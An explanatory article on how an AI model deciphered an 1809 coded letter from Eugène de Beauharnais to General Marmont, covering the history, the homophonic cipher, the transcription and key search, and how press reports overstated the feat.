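# How GPT-6 Astra deciphered an 1809 coded letter to General Marmont

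## The letter, the people and the kind of cipher

In September 2026 Carter Church, an AI engineer at the American cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, published a reading of a coded French military letter from March 1809. Eugène de Beauharnais, Napoleon's stepson and viceroy of Italy, had sent it to General Auguste de Marmont, who commanded the French troops in Dalmatia, on the eastern shore of the Adriatic. The key to the cipher was lost, and no modern reader had deciphered the letter. Church gave a printed picture of it to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that works with images as well as words. Church (2026) reports in *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* that the model transcribed the signs and worked out what they stood for in about six hours. The deciphered text is a briefing on where the French, allied and Austrian armies stood just before France and Austria went to war.

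The model ran for those six hours, but the whole project took about a week, since Church writes that he got the idea a week before publishing, from a post about another old cipher that someone had solved with the same model. He is 27 and had never broken a cipher before. In an AFP story that Blick published as *L'IA résout une énigme napoléonienne indéchiffrable depuis 200 ans* (2026), he estimated that the job could have taken weeks without digital tools and said that AI mostly brings perseverance.

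The work is from September 2026, though most of the headlines are from October. Church dated his write-up 18 September and posted a thread about it on X on 30 September. La Presse de Tunisie's *1809, l'ordre de Napoléon ; 2026, la solution* (2026) gave both dates the next day. Wide coverage began on 2 October with Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* and Euronews' *AI decodes 217-year-old Napoleonic letter in 6 hours* (2026). In Russia, Рябинина's *ИИ расшифровал послание Наполеона от 1809 года* (2026) relayed a report from The Daily Telegraph the same day. New articles about the same six-hour run were still appearing more than three weeks later.

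### March 1809

Austria had ceded Dalmatia at the end of 1805 to the Kingdom of Italy, a client state that Eugène governed for his stepfather, Napoleon. Marmont, an artillery officer and an old friend of Napoleon's, had run Dalmatia since 1806.

By early 1809 the Austrian government wanted to fight Napoleon again. He had deposed the Spanish Bourbons the previous spring and given their throne to his brother. In Church's summary of the histories, the Austrians concluded that the Habsburgs would be next unless they struck while Napoleon's best troops were tied down in Spain. Those who wanted war could point to Bailén, where a French corps had surrendered to the Spanish in July 1808. On 8 February 1809 Austria resolved on war. Archduke Charles, the emperor's younger brother, had spent three years rebuilding the army, which now had 340,000 regulars, plus a new militia with a nominal strength of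 240,000.

Napoleon had already left Spain in a hurry. The historian Thiers writes in *Histoire du Consulat et de l'Empire* that Napoleon reached Paris on the night of 22 to 23 January, and that the French public increasingly disliked the Spanish war, especially once it seemed likely to bring a new break with Austria.

Marmont had a small force, and Austrian territory lay between it and every other French army. Church cites Napoleon's own count of about 13,000 men; History of War's *Auguste Frédéric Louis Viesse de Marmont, Duc de Raguse, 1774-1852* gives 10,500 for the campaign that followed. Once war began, Marmont would have to decide for himself when to move and in which direction, and he could hardly do that well without knowing where everyone else was. So on 16 March Napoleon wrote to Eugène and told him to send Marmont that information in cipher.

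Eugène sent the coded letter after Napoleon's order of 16 March. In the one line he left in plain French, he mentions his letters of the 8th, the 14th and the 20th of the current month. Church places the letter about two weeks before Austria invaded Bavaria in April. Some reports confuse the letter with the order. 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra破解拿破仑1809年密信，揭示战前军事部署* (2026), for example, dates the letter to 16 March and names Napoleon as its author.

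The same line opens by addressing "Monsieur le Général Marmont", which is the correct rank. Marmont became a marshal only in July 1809, after the battle of Wagram, as La Presse de Tunisie points out. Live Science calls him Marshal a few months too early, as did the online list of unsolved ciphers where Church found the letter. The list's entry, "Encoded Letter to Marshal Marmont (1807)", also had the wrong year.

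The letter needed a cipher because it listed French and allied positions from Bavaria to Poland, and Austria was about to attack. An officer carrying it from Italy to Dalmatia would have had to cross Austrian ground or sail down the Adriatic, and the enemy might catch him on either route. Ordinary post was no safer. HistoryNet describes the "black chambers" of eighteenth-century Europe, offices that opened other people's mail, decoded it and sent it on. Governments and armies used ciphers so heavily that thousands of encrypted documents still lie in European archives, according to the AFP story in Blick.

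### How the cipher hides the text

The *plaintext* is the readable text that the writer wants to hide, in this case French. The *key* is the table that matches each piece of plaintext with the sign to write in its place, and sender and recipient each need a copy. A *sign* is one distinct symbol. Eugène's signs were two-digit numbers, ordinary letters and invented marks. A *cipher unit* is one occurrence of a sign, so a sign that appears nine times makes nine units. Church counts 1,300 units and 155 signs in the Marmont letter, an average of a little over eight units per sign.

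In the simplest kind of cipher, *simple substitution*, every letter has exactly one sign. Codebreakers can use letter frequencies to break it, because each sign appears as often as the letter it stands for. If E is the most common letter in the plaintext, its sign is the most common in the cipher. This saves them from trying every way to pair 26 letters with 26 signs, which would be impractical because there are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶.

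The start of the letter's plain line will do as an example: *Vous avez dû recevoir, Monsieur le Général Marmont, mes lettres*. It has 52 letters. The table below gives the number of times each sign would appear if Eugène had enciphered these words in two different ways. In the middle column every letter has one sign. In the right-hand column E has four signs and R has two, and the writer switches between them. (This allocation is made up for the example. It is not Eugène's.)

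| Letters | Count per sign, one sign for each letter | Count per sign, with extra signs for E and R |
|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| R | 6 | 3, 3 |
| M, O, S | 4 each | 4 each |
| A, L, N, T, U, V | 3 each | 3 each |
| I | 2 | 2 |
| C, D, G, Z | 1 each | 1 each |

In the middle column, one sign appears ten times and the next most common appears six times. E is by far the most common letter in French, so an analyst can be fairly confident that the first sign stands for E. That helps identify the signs next to it. In *lettres*, for instance, a doubled sign follows an E, and French regularly doubles only some letters. If the analyst guesses T, T must also replace that sign everywhere else, and a wrong guess soon produces text that doesn't look like French. Fifty-two letters is a short text for this method. With a thousand or more, the counts come close to the usual French proportions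 and the method becomes routine.

The right-hand column no longer has the peak. Its most frequent signs stand for M, O and S, so an analyst who took any of them for E would be wrong. The four signs for E fall in the middle of the count, where their frequency doesn't distinguish them from the signs for A, L or I. A cipher that gives a common letter several interchangeable signs is called a *homophonic cipher*, and the Marmont letter uses one.

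The French cipher historian Daniel Tant compiled a partial key, which ARCSI, a French association for the history and practice of ciphers, hosts as *Code entre Eugène de Beauharnais et le Général Grammont* (with "Grammont" for Marmont). For example, Eugène could write C as 47 or ∆, and O as 42 or y. Letters used as signs stand for other letters, such as e for L and a for G.

Extra signs also multiply the possible keys. If each of 155 signs could stand for any of 26 letters, there would be 26¹⁵⁵ possible keys, or roughly 10²¹⁹. As with simple substitution, though, whether someone can break the cipher depends less on that number than on how much of the language's pattern remains. Church writes that counting frequencies in a homophonic cipher "gets you nowhere", which is about right for single signs, but sequences of signs keep some of the pattern. In French a U nearly always follows a Q, however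 many signs the writer has for U. With three signs for U, the pair QU becomes three different pairs, each of them rarer, so the regularity is fainter and takes more text or more searching to find. The search that Church describes relied on such regularities, scoring trial readings by how closely their runs of three to five letters resembled real French.

Two further devices obscure the pattern even more. One is the *word-sign*, which stands for a whole word. Church found 29 in the letter, including signs for *de*, *que*, *les*, *vous* and *général*. Word-signs save the writer time and remove some of the most predictable letters from the text. When *que* is a single sign, the solver loses one of the most common places to look for a Q followed by a U. If the solver mistakes that sign for a letter, no letter will fit, and otherwise good French will stop making sense wherever the sign occurs.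 The ARCSI table has a long column of such words, from *à* to *vous*, including *virgule* (comma), but the spaces for their signs are blank.

A *null* is a sign that stands for nothing. The writer inserts nulls to mislead, and the recipient, whose key lists them, skips them. A null between a Q and a U hides the pair, and a null used often can look like a common letter. The analyst therefore has to consider that any unexplained sign might be a letter, a word or nothing.

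### Who could not read it

Anyone with the key could still read the letter. Marmont or an officer on his staff would have looked up each sign and written the French underneath, which was slow but needed no ingenuity.

Another French dispatch, from three years later, still has its decoded text attached. On 19 October 1812 the minister of war, Henri Clarke, wrote from Paris to General Caffarelli in Spain, with some passages in cipher. Hansky, who owns the original, reports in *Dispatch from Minister of War Henri Clarke to General Caffarelli* (2021) that someone glued a strip of paper to it with a translation of the coded parts. This was most likely a person on Caffarelli's staff who had the key at hand. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps the list of unsolved ciphers on which Church found the Marmont letter, identified the dispatch's system on his website, Cryptiana (2021), as one that the British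 called the "Great Paris Cipher". Its code table survives in the French army archives at Vincennes, so the strip can be checked against it. No decoded copy or complete key has been found for the Marmont letter.

The phrase "Unread for 217 years" in Church's subtitle therefore applies to later readers who had no key. Church also writes that for all that time "nobody alive could read it", which goes too far, since Eugène and Marmont were both alive in 1809 and shared a cipher. Outsiders could not attempt the letter until 1969, when a French army journal published the only known image of it, 57 years before Church's solution. By 2026, Tant's partial key already covered about a third of the units. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) more accurately describes the letter as having gone 217 years "without a full reading".

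## What survived: a printed image and a partial key

Before Church began, anyone trying to decipher the letter had two documents to work from, both online: the picture from the 1969 French army journal and Tant's table. The two differed on the year.

### The plate

The picture comes from Lieutenant-Colonel J. Vilcoq's article "Le Chiffre sous le Premier Empire" (Ciphers under the First Empire), in the *Revue historique des Armées*, a French journal of military history. Cavarroc's *les articles consacrés au chiffre dans la revue historique des armées* lists six articles on ciphers from that journal between 1946 and 1986. Vilcoq's is the only one about Napoleon's ciphers. It is on pages 22 to 27 of the fourth issue of 1969, and the letter is on a plate after page 24.

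The journal printed a reproduction of the letter in 1969, and Persée, a French archive of academic journals, later scanned the issue. Linternaute's *Une lettre militaire envoyée sur ordre de Napoléon déchiffrée après 217 ans* (2026) mistakenly describes the only image as a low-resolution scan that the journal published in 1969. A new scan of the printed page might be sharper than the one Church used.

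That scan measures 1,202 by 1,836 pixels, which is smaller than a screenshot from a modern phone. It shows one line of plain French above 24 rows of cipher. The 1,300 cipher units average about 54 per row, and Church estimates that each sign is roughly nineteen pixels wide. If the sign is a two-digit number, each digit is only nine or ten pixels wide.

A single misread digit can turn one sign into another. In Tant's table, 12 is M and 17 is Y, 22 is A and 27 is G, and 35 is E and 55 is P. The invented marks are even harder to read. A smudged digit has only ten possible readings, but an unfamiliar squiggle could be a new sign or a careless version of an earlier one, and nothing on the plate shows which. If the 1969 printing or the later scan lost a pen stroke, there is no second image to reveal it.

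The plate also gives the wrong year, 1807, as does Tomokiyo's list. No one could correct the error from the plain line, because it includes neither the month nor the year.

The wrong date could mislead a codebreaker, because a common way to start breaking a cipher is to guess a word that the text probably contains and look for a place where it fits. In 1807 France was at war with Prussia and Russia, so a solver who trusted the date would have tried names from the wrong war. A historian looking for related letters would have searched the wrong volume of Eugène's correspondence.

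### Tant's table

The sheet that ARCSI hosts has the right year, 1809, but the wrong name, Grammont. A solver who searched for Marmont and 1807 would have missed it because neither term matches.

The sheet for Eugène's cipher is one item in a larger collection, and it gives no archive or document as the source of its values. Tant also lists ciphers that are not yet on the site, with their archive shelf marks. The earliest are coded instructions from Emperor Charles V in 1519. He asks readers of ARCSI to tell him about any coded messages or keys they find.

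Most of the sheet is an alphabet with one or two signs against each letter. These are the entries for the letters in Marmont's name:

| Letter | Signs in Tant's table |
|---|---|
| M | 12, i |
| A | 22 |
| R | 79 |
| O | 42, y |
| N | 31, x |
| T | 65, q |

The table gives two signs each for M, O, N and T, but only one each for A and R. Because M appears twice in MARMONT, the clerk makes five choices and can write the name in 2⁵ = 32 ways. Two of these are 12 22 79 12 42 31 65 and i 22 79 i y x q, which share only 22 79, the signs for A and R. An analyst looking for repetitions of the general's name could see both and not connect them.

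The real key probably had more signs for A and R than Tant's table does. The table has one sign for E and two for Z, one of the rarest letters in French. A homophonic cipher would give common letters more signs than rare ones, so the table must lack most of the signs for E. The table is also too small to account for the coded letter. Church's solution assigns 29 of the letter's 155 signs to words and two to a doubled S, which leaves well over a hundred for single letters and nulls, far more than the table has.

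ARCSI's sheet has about 40 signs in its letter column. Church counts 33 letter values, the figure that Linternaute and other outlets repeat, and calculates that they account for 435 of the letter's 1,300 units. By those figures, Tant had a fifth of the signs, but they covered a third of the text because each occurred about 13 times on average, compared with about seven for the others.

A third of a text is still a long way from a reading. Suppose that the letter contained the words *la position des armées* ("the position of the armies"), spelled out letter by letter, and that the table supplied six of the nineteen letters. (The phrase and the choice of letters are made up for the example.) The solver would see this:

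· a · · · i · · · n · · s · · · e · s

The text has no spaces between words. The first A can be read but the second can't, because the clerk wrote it with a sign that is missing from the table. Each gap could be almost any letter, including one the solver has already matched to another sign.

The table has a column of words with no signs beside them, which is odd because someone who works out a word-sign from a letter learns the sign and the word together and would write down both. This suggests that Tant got the words from a form or some other document rather than by breaking a message, though ARCSI's sheet doesn't confirm it.

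Even without signs, the list showed a solver what kind of word to expect. It has 29 entries, counting *sa Majesté* as one, and nearly all are short, common words such as *dans*, *pour* and *leur*. The words Church gives as examples of word-signs all appear in Tant's column. Church also counts 29 word-signs in the letter, but the two lists may not be identical, because a word, like a letter, can have more than one sign.

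Other codes in the collection rely much more on words. One that names General Clausel has about 250 numbered entries in the part that ARCSI shows, and a single number can stand for several related words. For example, 141 means *général*, *générale* or *généraux*. By comparison, Eugène's cipher was an enlarged alphabet with a few dozen words added.

### Small ciphers and great ones

Napoleon's army had two grades of cipher, the *petits chiffres* (small ciphers) and the *grands chiffres* (great ciphers). In *Le déclin de l'art de chiffrer sous Napoléon*, Lehning (2020) argues that the people handling both lacked skill. France had led Europe in cryptography in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but the Revolution abolished the royal black chamber, and Lehning thinks this stopped expertise from passing from one generation to the next. Some small ciphers were simple substitutions. The great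 ciphers were more secure in principle, but Lehning thinks their users handled them so badly that they effectively reduced them to small ciphers.

The sizes of four of these systems give an idea of where the Marmont letter belongs:

| System | In use | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Eugène's cipher with Marmont | 1809 | 155 signs in the one known letter |
| A code of Marmont's | 1811 | about 150 entries |
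| Code in a dispatch from Marshal Berthier | 1813 | numbers up to 177 |
| Great Paris Cipher | 1812 | about 1,200 entries, later 1,400 |

The 1811 figure comes from Tomokiyo, who used it in his entry on the Marmont letter to suggest that the earlier cipher was probably not large either. The letter supports this, although 155 is a minimum because the plate would not show signs that were in the clerk's key but that he didn't need that day. In a comment under Cryptiana's *Transcoding of Message in Code by Napoleon's General (1812)* (2021), Tomokiyo also mentions a reconstructed key that he found in a search of the Spanish archives. It was for a "small cipher" between Marmont and a correspondent named Jardet, so a small cipher would not have been unusual for Marmont.

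Codes of this size could be broken by hand if the users were careless. In September 1813 Berthier, Napoleon's chief of staff, sent out a dispatch in more than one copy. His clerks enciphered almost all of one copy and only parts of another. In the second, an order to go somewhere "le plus tôt possible" (as soon as possible) is followed by the numbers 167, 138, 169. The next words should be *sur* and a place name, so 167 is probably S, 138 U and 169 R. Near the end, the name of a town contains U and R between two unknown numbers. The campaign was in Germany, so the name probably ends in *-burg*, which would make the unknown numbers B and G. Lehning applies these values to the copy that is almost all in cipher and continues in the same way until he can read the order, which was to march to the river Saale.

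There was no second copy of the Marmont letter, and Eugène hadn't mixed plain and coded phrases, a practice Lehning calls almost systematic in the army. Nearly everything after the first line is in cipher. A solver therefore had to rely on the statistics of the text itself.

Fortunately, the Marmont letter is long for the size of its key. It has 1,300 units, and each entry in the key occurs more than eight times on average. In the Great Paris Cipher, which has 1,400 entries, a letter of that length would use each entry less than once on average. Hansky traces that system to a seventeenth-century diplomatic code, which the French enlarged for the war in Spain with the names of places, rivers and commanders. The river Tagus had its own number, 1383. In Clarke's dispatch of 1812, the one with the decoded strip, the three coded passages contain 27 numbers and none occurs twice, so nobody could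 learn anything from their frequencies.

The British needed many intercepted dispatches to break the Great Paris Cipher. George Scovell, an officer on Wellington's staff, spent months rebuilding large parts of its code table from dispatches that guerrillas and scouts had taken from French couriers. He could combine the dispatches because the French didn't change the table regularly. His papers contain 41 of the originals. Only one letter in Eugène's cipher has been found, but one was enough because the cipher's key is small.

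### Why nobody had read it

French experts were interested in such ciphers long before 1969. In 1896 Bazeries, an army officer and one of the best codebreakers of his day, published *Les "chiffres" de Napoléon Ier pendant la campagne de 1813*, a 57-page work that drew on unpublished papers from the siege of Hamburg. He had the skill to work on the Marmont letter, but he would have needed to see it.

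Vilcoq's plate made that possible, though only for people who came across a six-page article in a specialist journal. Codebreakers look for unsolved letters on Tomokiyo's list. Cipherbrain's *Norbert Biermann solves encrypted letters from the 17th century* calls his site, Cryptiana, a treasure trove and gives an example of a solution that came from it. In 1690 the French minister Louvois sent five coded letters to an officer named Lauzun, and a codebreaker of the time failed to read them. Tomokiyo discussed the correspondence on his site, and Biermann, a reader of the Cipherbrain blog, solved the letters more than three centuries after the first attempt.

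For that to happen, the visitor needs the coded text. When Tomokiyo added a French letter of 1657 to the list in October 2025, he posted his own transcription of it on Cryptiana. For the Marmont letter, he described the system but quoted only the opening line, which was already in plain French, and left out the 24 rows that needed solving.

The gap stopped at least one person, Daniel Bourdeau, who tried the Marmont letter and gave up. In the weeks before Church began, he had read or partly read more than thirty ciphers from such lists, apparently also with AI models. Bourdeau seems to have written the most recent solver's notes that Church found on the letter, which include the line "There is nothing to work on" and the explanation that the ciphertext was not published anywhere within reach. It was in fact on Persée, but as a photograph of handwritten signs inside a scanned journal, so an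 ordinary text search would not find it.

No transcription of the plate existed, so even after a solver found it, someone had to identify all 1,300 units from a poor image before work on the cipher could begin. Church points out that transcription and codebreaking are usually separate skills and often separate careers. The work also required good French, preferably the military French of 1809. Solving the cipher would yield only one letter, which might contain nothing new.

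There is little evidence that cryptologists had attacked the cipher before. Someone had recovered or copied out the values in Tant's table, and Bourdeau had stopped for lack of a text, but there is no record of anyone working through the plate and failing. Alvy (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra descifra otro secreto*, nevertheless objects to Church's repeated description of the cipher as not very strong, saying that it had resisted cryptologists' attacks until now.

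Church thinks the letter went undeciphered because the work took too much effort for what it promised. He headed one of the last sections of his write-up "A problem nobody could afford". In a post on X quoted by Linternaute, he wrote that the cipher is not difficult and that cryptographers could easily have broken it given the time and energy. In his view, the laborious part was to transcribe, catalogue, translate and then break it. Antipov (2026), in *Историки ждали больше двух веков. GPT-6 Astra за 6 часов расшифровала письмо*, reports him as saying that a qualified specialist could have done it decades ago. The plate was in print from 1969, so that could have been as early as 1970.

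Nobody tried this, so it is a judgement, but it is plausible. A patient specialist with the plate and a table like Tant's would have started with the values of a third of the units and had enough repeated signs to test each guess. It is less clear whether the table was available in 1970, since ARCSI's sheet has no compilation date. Without it, the specialist would have had to find those values too.

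## How the model read the image and found the key

Church left this work to GPT-6 Astra. He had never broken a cipher, and The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) reports that he needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. But his job had given him relevant experience. According to 凤凰网's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026), he has worked in security operations for more than ten years and now focuses on AI agents, systems in which a model carries out a long chain of tasks by itself. He treated the letter as a task for an agent.

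The public could buy access to the model. The programmer Simon Willison used it through a subscription he already had, and calculated that one picture of a pelican on a bicycle would cost $4.24 at OpenAI's developer prices. OpenAI calls it the best model to date for software engineering, a skill that mattered here because searching for the key required a program.

Church describes the work in six steps. The first five produced the reading, and in the sixth he tried to disprove it, for example by repeating the search without texts from Napoleon's time.

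### Transcribing the plate

Astra first turned the plate into a list of signs that a program could count. It cut the image into rows, read each row and gave every visibly different mark a provisional name. It gave separate names even to marks that might be the same sign in slightly different handwriting. This produced 1,320 units under 175 provisional names. Astra then compared the marks and merged those it judged to be the same. The final count was 1,300 units and 155 signs.

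Keeping doubtful marks apart at first was safer than merging them. Suppose that a sign for E occurs eight times, and that the clerk drew it with an extra hook in three of those places. A solver who treats the hooked form as a separate sign has two signs for E. A homophonic cipher already uses several signs for the same letter, so the text can still come out right, although the solver has less evidence for each sign than if all eight occurrences were counted together. Merging two different signs does more damage. If the solver treats a sign for E and a similar-looking sign for T as the same, no letter will fit everywhere that the merged sign occurs.

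Merging explains the drop from 175 signs to 155, but not the drop from 1,320 units to 1,300, because two marks of the same sign still count as two units. 凤凰网 attributes both drops to the comparison of handwriting, but the drop in units must have another cause. Astra might at first have counted two strokes of one sign as separate signs, or counted a few signs twice where pieces of the image overlapped.

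AI transcriptions of old handwriting can contain many errors. The Straits Times reports that a system trained on the medieval registers of Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris gets 88% to 94% of the characters right. At those rates, 78 to 156 of the Marmont letter's 1,300 units would be wrong. The comparison is loose, since the registers are in heavily abbreviated Latin, but even a much better transcription would probably have left some mistakes to find in the later steps.

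Codebreakers usually finish the transcription before they look for the key. *Historical Cryptology*, a textbook chapter, treats transcription as a separate stage. A team that included the codebreaker George Lasry did this with the lost letters of Mary, Queen of Scots, which contain 191 different signs. The team spent several months on transcription and then fed the result into a program that searched for the key, according to National Geographic's *Decoded secret letters reveal royal plot against Queen Elizabeth I*. It had dozens of letters to copy, so those months don't compare directly with Church's hours. The team also had to guess the language, and Lasry's first guess was Italian. The uncoded opening line of the Marmont letter made French the obvious choice.

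In Church's project, the two stages ran as one workflow. Astra could go back to the image while breaking the code, and did so in the fifth step.

### Filling in the known values

In the second step, Astra filled in the parts of the transcription that were already known. It took Tant's 33 letter values as correct, which covered 435 of the 1,300 units. It also kept the word CONSEQUENT in row 14 because the clerk had written it in ordinary letters. Those ten letters brought the known part to about 445 units, or 34%.

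The word *conséquent* in row 14 could easily have caused an error, because ordinary letters are also signs in this cipher. A solver who applied Tant's table to the row without noticing the word would have turned both E's into L's and the Q into a T. A solver who recognises the word can use it to help work out the signs next to it, since *conséquent* often follows *par* in French. 凤凰网 reports that Astra used the word to read more of the text.

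Knowing a third of the units helps, even with so many gaps in the text. If the known units were scattered at random, about 70% of three-letter sequences would contain at least one known letter to test guesses against (1 − (2/3)³). But only one sequence in 27 would be completely readable, and 122 signs still had no value, far too many for any computer to try every combination of letters.

### Searching for the rest

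In the third step, Astra wrote a program to find letters for the remaining signs in the partly filled text. The program had to measure how much a trial reading resembled French and gradually improve a bad key.

To measure the resemblance, it used the frequencies of three-, four- and five-letter sequences in works by Victor Hugo and Alexandre Dumas and in Marmont's memoirs. Novels and dispatches share the common words and endings that produce most of a language's letter sequences, so the novels were useful even though they were written decades after the letter and on different subjects. The memoirs were closer to the letter in subject and vocabulary.

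Suppose that the text contains *no·bre*, with one unidentified sign in the gap. Three three-letter sequences include that sign. The program looks up how often each of them occurs in the reference texts and adds the logarithms of the frequencies, which amounts to multiplying the frequencies themselves. (The frequencies in the table are made up, and rounded to powers of ten to keep the sums easy.)

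| Letter tried | Reading | Frequency of the three sequences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | nombre | NOM 1 in 1,000; OMB 1 in 1,000; MBR 1 in 1,000 | −3 − 3 − 3 = −9 |
| N | nonbre | NON 1 in 1,000; ONB 1 in 100,000; NBR 1 in 1,000,000 | −3 − 5 − 6 = −14 |
| T | notbre | NOT 1 in 1,000; OTB 1 in 1,000,000; TBR 1 in 1,000,000 | −3 − 6 − 6 = −15 |

M gets the best score, and *nombre* is French for "number". All three letters score equally well in the first sequence, so only the other two sequences distinguish them.

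Longer letter sequences distinguish good readings from bad ones more sharply, but they need more reference text. There are 17,576 possible three-letter sequences and nearly 12 million five-letter sequences, most of which never occur even in a long novel. A program that uses three lengths together can still get some guidance from the shorter sequences where the longer ones are too rare to count.

In the real letter, most of the neighbouring signs were also unknown, so the program couldn't fill the gaps one at a time and had to evaluate each trial key as a whole by the text it produced. Each unidentified sign occurred about seven times. Every occurrence belongs to three three-letter sequences, four four-letter sequences and five five-letter sequences, so changing the value of one sign changed about 84 sequences. A wrong letter can fit in one or two places, but it is much less likely to fit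 in all seven.

The program improved the key by *simulated annealing*. It started with a trial key and changed it at random, for instance by giving one sign a different letter. It kept every change that improved the score of the resulting text. It also kept some changes that worsened the score, but less and less often as the search went on.

In the standard version of the method, the probability of keeping a harmful change is e^(−d/T), where *d* is the drop in the score and *T* is the temperature, a number that starts high and falls during the search. The next table gives this probability for three drops at three temperatures, again only as examples. A drop of 5 is the difference in score between M and N in *no·bre*.

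| Drop in score | Temperature 10 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 5 | 61% | 8% | 0.005% |
| 20 | 14% | 0.005% | practically 0 |

The program accepts many bad changes early on, including some very bad ones, but near the end it rejects almost every change that doesn't improve the text.

A program that never accepted a change that lowered the score could get stuck on a wrong key. Suppose the trial key assigns N to the sign for Q and T to the sign for U. Every QU then comes out as NT, one of the most common pairs in French. Correcting only the first sign gives QT, which hardly ever occurs, and correcting only the second gives NU, which is less common than NT. Either correction alone may therefore lower the score, although making both would raise it. At a high temperature, the program can accept NU for a while and then find QU.

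None of this was new to codebreaking, as 凤凰网 points out. A search of this kind may not recover the whole key. Lasry's *Deciphering Historical Syllabic Ciphers* presents a computer technique for harder ciphers, in which some signs stand for syllables. It recovers significant parts of the key, and a person completes the rest by hand. The search for the Marmont key had a similar limit, because it looked for single letters and some of the signs stood for something else.

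### Words, double letters and nulls

After the search, some signs still produced errors in otherwise good French. In the fourth step, Astra tried reading these signs as whole words instead of letters. It found 29 word-signs and two more signs that stood for a doubled S.

The second sentence of the solved letter, which Linternaute quotes from Church's transcription, begins "Je m'empresse aujourd'hui de vous donner connaissance" (I hasten today to inform you). It contains *de* and *vous*, which both have word-signs in this cipher, and a double S in both *empresse* and *connaissance*. If the clerk used a double-S sign in *connaissance*, a program that allowed only one letter per sign would probably have assigned it S and produced *connaisance*, which is misspelled but still looks very much like French. A sign for *vous* is easier to notice, because any single letter in its place runs into the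 words on either side.

Some signs were nulls, as Antipov reports, and the sentences around them read properly once the solver leaves them out.

A solver who can read an awkward sign as a convenient word, or delete it as a null, can make a wrong reading look better than it is. The fifth step made this harder. When a value made the French smoother in one place, Astra checked it everywhere else the sign occurred and kept it only if it improved the text every time. A sign might read well as *que* in one sentence by accident, but this is unlikely to happen in seven. The rule can't help with a sign that occurs only once, which is why five signs remain ambiguous, according to The News International.

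Astra made these comparisons on the plate itself, so a value that didn't fit in one place could also reveal a transcription error. For example, if a number transcribed as 22 made no sense as A but did make sense as G, which is 27, the obvious next step was to recheck the second digit.

This carries some risk of circular reasoning, because the same model read the image and proposed the values. A reader who expects a G is more likely to see a 7 in a blurred digit. The risk is greatest for rare signs and the invented marks. It is small for common numbers, because the model would have had to misread many separate places and happen to produce good French each time.

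After the five steps, Church had a key and a French text for the whole letter. He published them with the transcription and a script that regenerates the reading from the other files.

### "One prompt and one image"

Live Science, drawing on Church's post on X, reports that he gave the model "one prompt and one image". In the Tom's Hardware story *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*, Tyson (2026) describes a "single-prompt AI run" that solved the letter from a single image. A reader could conclude that the model had no other information to work from.

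Church does write that everything "came out of one image", which is accurate for the coded text, since the plate was its only source. But elsewhere in the same write-up he names two files "where this work begins", the plate and Tant's table. The search then needed a third kind of material, ordinary French:

| Material | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| The plate | All 1,300 units of the coded text |
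| Tant's table | 33 letter values, enough for 435 units |
| Works by Hugo and Dumas, Marmont's memoirs | The frequencies of French letter sequences |

Antipov makes the same objection to the simpler versions of the story, and says that the AI did not start from a blank sheet.

"One image" might still accurately describe what Church himself provided. Linternaute reports that the model found Tant's table during its own research, and The News International reports that it linked the table to this letter, which nobody had done before. Church's write-up doesn't say who found the table. If Astra did, the find was useful, because ARCSI's sheet gets Marmont's name wrong. But the sheet does name Eugène, so the connection was fairly plain to anyone who had it open. 凤凰网 credits Church with discovering that Persée had digitised the plate.

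The claim that Church used "one prompt" is harder to confirm. In Antipov's account, Church had the model write the search program after it had finished the transcription, which sounds like a second instruction. 凤凰网 instead describes a continuous run in which Astra connected the tasks by itself. The prompt's wording and a session log would show which account is right, but neither 凤凰网 nor The News International mentions them among the files Church published. The steps of the solution are therefore much better documented than how much Church guided the model.

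A working codebreaker would also have used reference texts and the published table. But the model started with values for a third of the text, so the headline claim that it found the whole key is overstated. The Mary Stuart case suggests that a search can succeed without such a start, though Lasry's team had far more text to work with.

### What took six hours

Church reports "about six hours of model execution time", meaning the time the AI system spent running. Live Science writes that the task was complete "six hours later", which suggests one continuous run. That may be what happened, but the six hours could also be the total of several sessions.

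凤凰网 says those six hours covered transcription, codebreaking, programming and a comparison with historical sources. That averages about 17 seconds for each of the 1,300 units. A person might copy a clear two-digit number faster than that, but would still have to find the key.

The six hours don't include Church's own work. He first chose the letter and read the existing notes on it. Afterwards, according to 凤凰网, he spent several evenings organising the material, checking the historical background and preparing files so that others could reproduce the result. The Straits Times also reports that he spent evenings going over the solution before asking Tomokiyo to verify it. Church thinks the job could have taken weeks without digital tools, and that estimate should be compared with the six hours and these evenings combined.

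Church published his write-up on 18 September, about a week after the post about a 1941 Enigma message that gave him the idea. He read Bourdeau's notes before he started, and the Chinese site 凤凰网 dates Bourdeau's attempt to 15 September. If that date is right, Church had about three days for the run and the write-up, and may have done some of the checking after he published.

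## How the key was tested and who checked it

Church told Live Science that he "didn't believe it at first", because everyone has seen a model produce an outrageous claim. He changed his mind because he could test the solution mechanically. He said there is "essentially zero chance an incorrect key could produce coherent and historically consistent output". The News International repeats this argument but omits "essentially", which implies that a wrong key could never produce such output.

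Anyone who reads French can judge from the deciphered text alone whether it is coherent, but checking whether it fits the historical record requires other documents. In a letter this long, coherence is enough to rule out a completely wrong key, but it is much weaker evidence that any individual sign was read correctly.

### Why a wrong key would fail

A very short coded text can have many good readings. Suppose only seven signs of the letter had survived, all different. In a homophonic cipher, each could stand for any letter of the alphabet, so *soldats* (soldiers), *général* and *ennemis* (enemies) would fit equally well.

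The Marmont letter has 1,300 units but only 155 different signs, so 1,145 of the units repeat an earlier sign. A solver with a false reading in mind could pick any letter for a sign at its first appearance, but would have to use the same letter every time the sign recurred. These choices would soon determine most of the text, which would come out as gibberish.

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out a cipher's *unicity distance*, the length of coded text beyond which only one key is likely to give a sensible reading. To estimate it for the Marmont letter, we need to know how many keys are possible and how quickly wrong ones can be ruled out using the patterns of French.

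If each of the 155 signs can stand for any of 26 letters, there are about 10²¹⁹ possible keys. Choosing the letter for one sign takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits of information, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question.

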